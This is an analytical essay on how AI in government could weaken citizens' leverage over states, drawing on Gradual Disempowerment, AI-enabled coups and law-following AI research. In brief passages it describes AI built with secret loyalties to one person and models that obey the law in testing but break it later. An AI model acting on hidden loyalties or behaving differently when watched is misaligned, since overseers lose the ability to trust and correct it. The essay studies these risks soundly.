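*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, a link that the sociologist Charles Tilly traced through European history. By contrast, the rulers of rentier states, which live mainly on oil money or similar income, need little from ordinary people, who therefore have little leverage.

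More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, and much of that is tax on wages. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself with taxes on the companies that own the AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to behave more like a rentier state.

There are many historical objections to this argument. Stalin's Soviet Union depended on millions of workers and soldiers and treated them terribly. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts in order to teach obedience. The evidence on oil is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil didn't make them less democratic, while Michael Ross found that it has hindered democracy since the 1970s.

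Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this, because they claim only that rulers' dependence on their people limits how badly they can treat them. The Soviet case shows how much mistreatment that limit can allow. Norway looks like a more hopeful case, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But it kept taxing wages heavily, so its government never stopped depending on its workers.

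*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison with rentier states and proposes taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, before governments lose their incentive to act. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but it wouldn't restore their leverage, because the government's income would still come from AI.

### How officials get in the way

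In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament, but lawmakers got in and voted it down within hours. The judges who later removed him from office gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that security forces can use this kind of discretion, either as whole organisations or individually.

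Most officials, however, do what they are told, and objections do not always change the outcome. In Britain, HMRC staff suspended about 23,000 families' payments by hand. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax administration, warned in a 2017 memo that the agency had treated parents claiming childcare benefits wrongly, but managers ignored her. The acting head of the IRS resigned in April 2025 after the agency agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with ICE, and the sharing went ahead.

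The best reply is that the threat of refusal can restrain leaders without anyone refusing. A leader who expects soldiers to disobey won't give the order, so refusals will be rare even if the threat is strong. This is plausible but hard to check, because there is no record of the orders leaders decided not to give.

### What changes when AI does the work

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider what would happen if governments had artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They expect AGI to work as an "artificial bureaucrat". For example, several AI agents might prepare policy advice together, with one checking the licensing rules, another reading the case law and a third contacting outsiders for data. An official would then approve or reject the result.

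Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis showed in 2002 how decision-making had shifted in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials who met the public once made the decisions, then clerks made them at screens, and finally the people who designed the computer system did. So far this shift has mostly happened in routine work, but capable AI could extend it to work that needs judgement.

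Rulers have reasons besides cost to want AI officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that such officials, if a government can control them, won't take bribes, build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

One objection is that software can't arrest anyone. ICE still needed thousands of new officers and billions of dollars for detention. An Indian state could accurately spot fake firms but recovered little extra tax because its audit teams couldn't follow up. Armed drones and robots may eventually weaken this objection. Even before then, AI can replace the office staff who learn about an order early and could warn people.

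An illegal order is more likely to leak when more officials are needed to carry it out. Suppose an order needs 500 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is over 99%. If AI reduces the number of officials to ten, the chance falls to just under 10%.

Two things could offset this. Engineers and contractors have to build and run the AI, so some people could still refuse. But they may have to agree only once, when they install the system, and may never see the orders it later carries out. AI systems can also log everything they do, which could give an investigator a better record than testimony from 500 nervous witnesses. That helps only if somebody outside the government can read the logs and the government can't delete them.

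### Can oversight keep up?

The claim that enforcement will advance faster than citizens' means of checking it needs revising, because it conflates services with oversight. A chatbot that helps people file tax returns does very little for someone who wants to contest an audit, and a state could automate its services perfectly and still leave people with no way to challenge it. Automating enforcement before services could be safe if courts and auditors kept pace.

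Robodebt, which multiplied the Australian agency's cases about fiftyfold to 20,000 a week, shows how hard it could be for tribunals to keep pace with automated enforcement. If 5% of the people in those cases had appealed, appeals would have risen from 1,000 to 52,000 a year. A tribunal able to hear 2,000 a year would have had a 25-year backlog after the first year.

Defenders of government AI can correctly point out that enforcement isn't the largest category in most overall counts of its uses, and that some enforcement tools make officials easier to check, such as those auditors use to find corrupt contracts. But the counts provide almost no evidence of how strong oversight is, and oversight has weakened in some places. The IRS, for example, has lost most of the team that oversees its AI.

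This kind of weakening can happen without AI. *Why Populists Hollow Out Their States* (2026) describes elected leaders who dismantle or politicise parts of the bureaucracy and centralise coercive authority. AI could make that strategy easier by doing the work of the staff they drive out.

### Corridors, coups and gradual loss

Several writers have tried to work out where all this leads, and they disagree about who would end up with the power.

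The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly balanced. They call a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan", borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, and one strong enough to crush society a "despotic Leviathan". Free countries are in the corridor between the two, and they stay there only if society gains strength as the state does. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Mann similarly describes democracies as states with great reach but little arbitrary power, and Acemoglu and Robinson add an explanation of how they stay that way.

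Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments could watch people far more closely, but people could also use AI to build financial structures, false identities and ways of communicating that officials can't follow. They compare this to the shift away from cash. Electronic payments made most transactions easier to trace, but cryptocurrency gave money launderers new options.

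They also think more capable AI could handle the complicated tax returns of the rich. The software that starts mail audits of low-income tax credit claims picks those returns partly because they are simple. More capable AI might help, but the audit studies suggest that what the IRS designs a model to look for matters at least as much as how capable the model is.

The corridor is a useful metaphor, but nobody can use it to measure how close a country is to the edge. The theory is also hard to prove wrong, because under it AI may make the state either too strong or too weak.

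Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more specific in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, and they identify three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that others believe is neutral.
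- A few people could have sole access to AI that is unusually good at things like planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The plotters could be generals, politicians or people who run an AI company. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, to test them for hidden loyalties and to share access to powerful systems among several institutions. Such a coup depends on people who intend to take power illegitimately, so it is easier to guard against than a slow drift, but it could happen much faster.

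*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose power without anyone planning it, as each government and company replaces people with AI because its rivals are doing so. Life might improve, with less crime, less low-level corruption and better public services, while voters gradually lose influence over what the state does. Kulveit and colleagues believe that humans as a whole could eventually lose control, and they admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing it.

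| Account | Who ends up with too much power | Does anyone plan it? | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrow corridor | The state, or private groups if the state is weak | Not necessarily | A society that grows stronger along with the state |
| Bullock and colleagues | The state, or private groups with AI | Not necessarily | Human oversight, privacy technology, more public participation |
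| AI-enabled coups | A small group or one person | Yes | Shared access, tests for hidden loyalties, models that refuse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Perhaps no human at all | No | No complete plan |

These accounts differ on how much it matters which work governments automate first. In the corridor argument, automating enforcement first is dangerous if society can't keep up. Davidson and colleagues think who commands the police and military tools matters far more than the total number of enforcement tools. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, automating a benefits office is also risky, because it removes people whom the state used to need.

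### Replies to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens, but disputes that everyone would lose power. Wages might disappear, yet people would still own the companies and hold the offices. If AI did what its owners wanted, they would have no reason to keep competing until they lost control. The more likely result is a small group of owners and officials with enormous power. It puts the disempowerment of all humans, with reliably controlled AI, at about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals, though these are rough personal guesses. The reply isn't very reassuring for anyone worried about the balance between states and citizens.

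Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios leave out politics. They contain many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow them down, as though people would not organise as they lost influence. Jedlička also argues that people react to expectations as well as events. A rumour can start a run on a healthy bank, and fear of powerful AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or conflict before the AI exists. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

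This is a fair criticism of any forecast of smooth change. Public anger helped to end Robodebt, and Congress restricted the collection of phone records after Snowden's leaks. But the criticism doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI may weaken strikes and protests, and the Chinese studies give some support to the claim about protests.

In another reply, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether institutions today respond to citizens as well as the theory assumes. If they don't, AI has less to destroy, but people may also be less able to notice the loss and correct it.

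### Better enforcement and perfect enforcement

Better enforcement catches more of the people lawmakers wanted to catch, but perfect enforcement would punish every breach, including those lawmakers expected the police to ignore. Bullock and colleagues give an example from 2022, when Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions and rarely get a ticket.

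If the fine for a rolling stop is $200 and police catch one in a thousand, a commuter who does it 500 times a year pays an average of $100 a year. With perfect enforcement, the commuter would pay $100,000. Lawmakers would have to cut the fine to 20 cents to keep the average penalty the same. A government that installed cameras to catch every rolling stop and left the fine unchanged would make the average penalty a thousand times larger without a vote.

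Lawmakers could respond by changing the fine, and Bullock and colleagues hope automation will push them to update bad laws. That may happen with traffic laws. A legislature seems less likely to promptly rewrite thousands of old rules, especially those that mostly affect unpopular people.

Perfect enforcement would also have the advantage of being less selective. When police ignore most offences, they choose whom to stop, and they don't choose evenly. A speed camera fines everyone who drives past too fast, though somebody still decides which streets get cameras.

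Some legal changes have depended on people quietly breaking the law and mostly escaping punishment. Moxie Marlinspike, a cryptographer who co-founded the messaging app Signal, argued in 2013 that American states could hardly have legalised cannabis if nobody had ever tried it, or same-sex marriage if the police had caught every gay couple while gay sex was a crime.

Prevention, such as detaining organisers before a march, is a larger threat than punishment to reform through open civil disobedience. The Black students who sat at whites-only lunch counters in 1960 expected arrest, and their arrests won sympathy. Certain punishment wouldn't have stopped them, but a system that identified them in advance and kept them away from the counter might have.

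No government is close to enforcing all its laws perfectly, but enforcement is already nearly perfect for some people. The IRS estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and about 55% of income that nobody else reports. AI that checks more kinds of records could narrow that gap and make tax fairer. If it only made the wage checks stricter, it would widen the gap between people whose income the government can easily check and everyone else.

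### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If the danger is that AI will obey orders a person might refuse, developers could build AI that refuses illegal ones. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose designing AI agents to obey the law even when their users want them to break it. The agents would have legal duties without the rights of a person. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any public power.

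A law-following AI agent could have stopped CMS from sending ICE the Medicaid file in violation of a court order. If the agent had read the order and could tell which records belonged to lawful residents, it would have had a clear reason to refuse.

A law-following AI agent would have been less useful in the Dutch childcare scandal, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. The agent would have applied that reading faithfully, and faster than the officials did. The same problem arises with any oppressive rule that is legal. In a new dispute, the agent also needs someone to tell it what the law means, and that will often be the government's own lawyers.

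In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds law-following AI legally workable but doubts that developers can reliably build it, because a model may follow the law during testing and break it later.

Thousands of human officers each decide whether to obey an order, so a government can usually find some who will. If every AI agent is a copy of the same model, they may all refuse together, which is a much stronger check on the government. But the government can remove that check in one step by retraining or replacing the model.

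### AI for citizens and courts

Citizens can use AI too. Bullock and colleagues imagine personal agents that negotiate with government on people's behalf, or "digital twins" that model someone's views well enough to respond to public consultations for them.

Less ambitious help could be valuable much sooner. Michigan's fraud system and the IRS's postal audits both went against many people simply because they hadn't replied. An assistant that flagged the letter, explained it and drafted a reply would address the problem that made those systems so harmful.

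An AI helping someone appeal can argue only from the information that person has, while the agency holds the records and knows how the score works. The Dutch government wouldn't disclose SyRI's risk model even to a court, and a more capable assistant wouldn't have changed what the claimants could see. More appeals would also overwhelm courts unless governments paid for more judges or let AI do some of the judges' preparation. If the executive chooses that AI, the problem of concentrated power comes up again.

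*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that citizens' AI agents would be harder to coordinate than a ministry's, because a ministry's agents share one goal while each citizen's agent has its own. It proposes a public institution that works to strengthen individuals. Legal aid offices and the IRS's National Taxpayer Advocate already do this on a small scale, and AI could let them take many more cases.

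### Power from services

Automating services first, as some people would suggest, would still give governments power over people, because whoever runs a service can also withhold it. In June 2022 officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned more than 1,300 people's Covid health codes red. The codes were supposed to slow the virus, and a red one kept people off public transport and out of many buildings. These people weren't infected, but they had lost access to their savings in rural banks and some were planning to protest. After a public outcry the city punished five officials.

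Most inventories would have listed that system as a service or a health measure until officials misused it. A clerk could also refuse someone a permit for political reasons, but refusing more than a thousand people at once would have involved many clerks.

*Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, from Stanford's research centre CDDRL, reports a broader version of this argument by the political scientist Lucan Way, who uses Russia as his main case. Where the state controls most jobs and resources, people can lose their livelihoods for opposing the ruler, which makes autocracy more likely. AI could make people more dependent on the state if it replaced their wages with state payments.

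Many of the freest countries have generous welfare states, so such states aren't necessarily heading toward dictatorship. Their citizens have legal rights to the money and can go to court if it stops. An automated service is safest where officials can't suspend it for a particular person without giving a reason, and where people can still apply without the software.

### Can suppliers act as a check?

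Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, so a company might be able to refuse uses that officials would accept. The 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest test of this so far. It concerned military contracts, but one of the disputed uses was domestic surveillance.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

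The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar the model from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

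The majority accepted the government's main concern. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would refuse security work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by the contract. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

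Both sides have a serious argument. Elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they defend the country. A supplier that can secretly change how a military system behaves has a dangerous kind of power, and Davidson and colleagues include AI companies among the possible plotters. But Anthropic stated its limits openly during negotiations, which is very different from sabotage. Lawful purposes can also include a lot of surveillance, particularly where Congress hasn't yet considered what AI makes possible.

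Anthropic's refusal made the disagreement public, so voters and lawmakers learned what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do. It is less clear that the refusal prevented anything. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, and a government can also run freely downloadable models, whose makers can't control how it uses them. A supplier's refusal blocks a use only if every other capable supplier refuses too, or if the government can't switch quickly.

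If Anthropic wins the lawsuits, the government will have to stop punishing it, and other companies will find it less risky to refuse. But the Pentagon would still be free to buy from a company that sets no limits.
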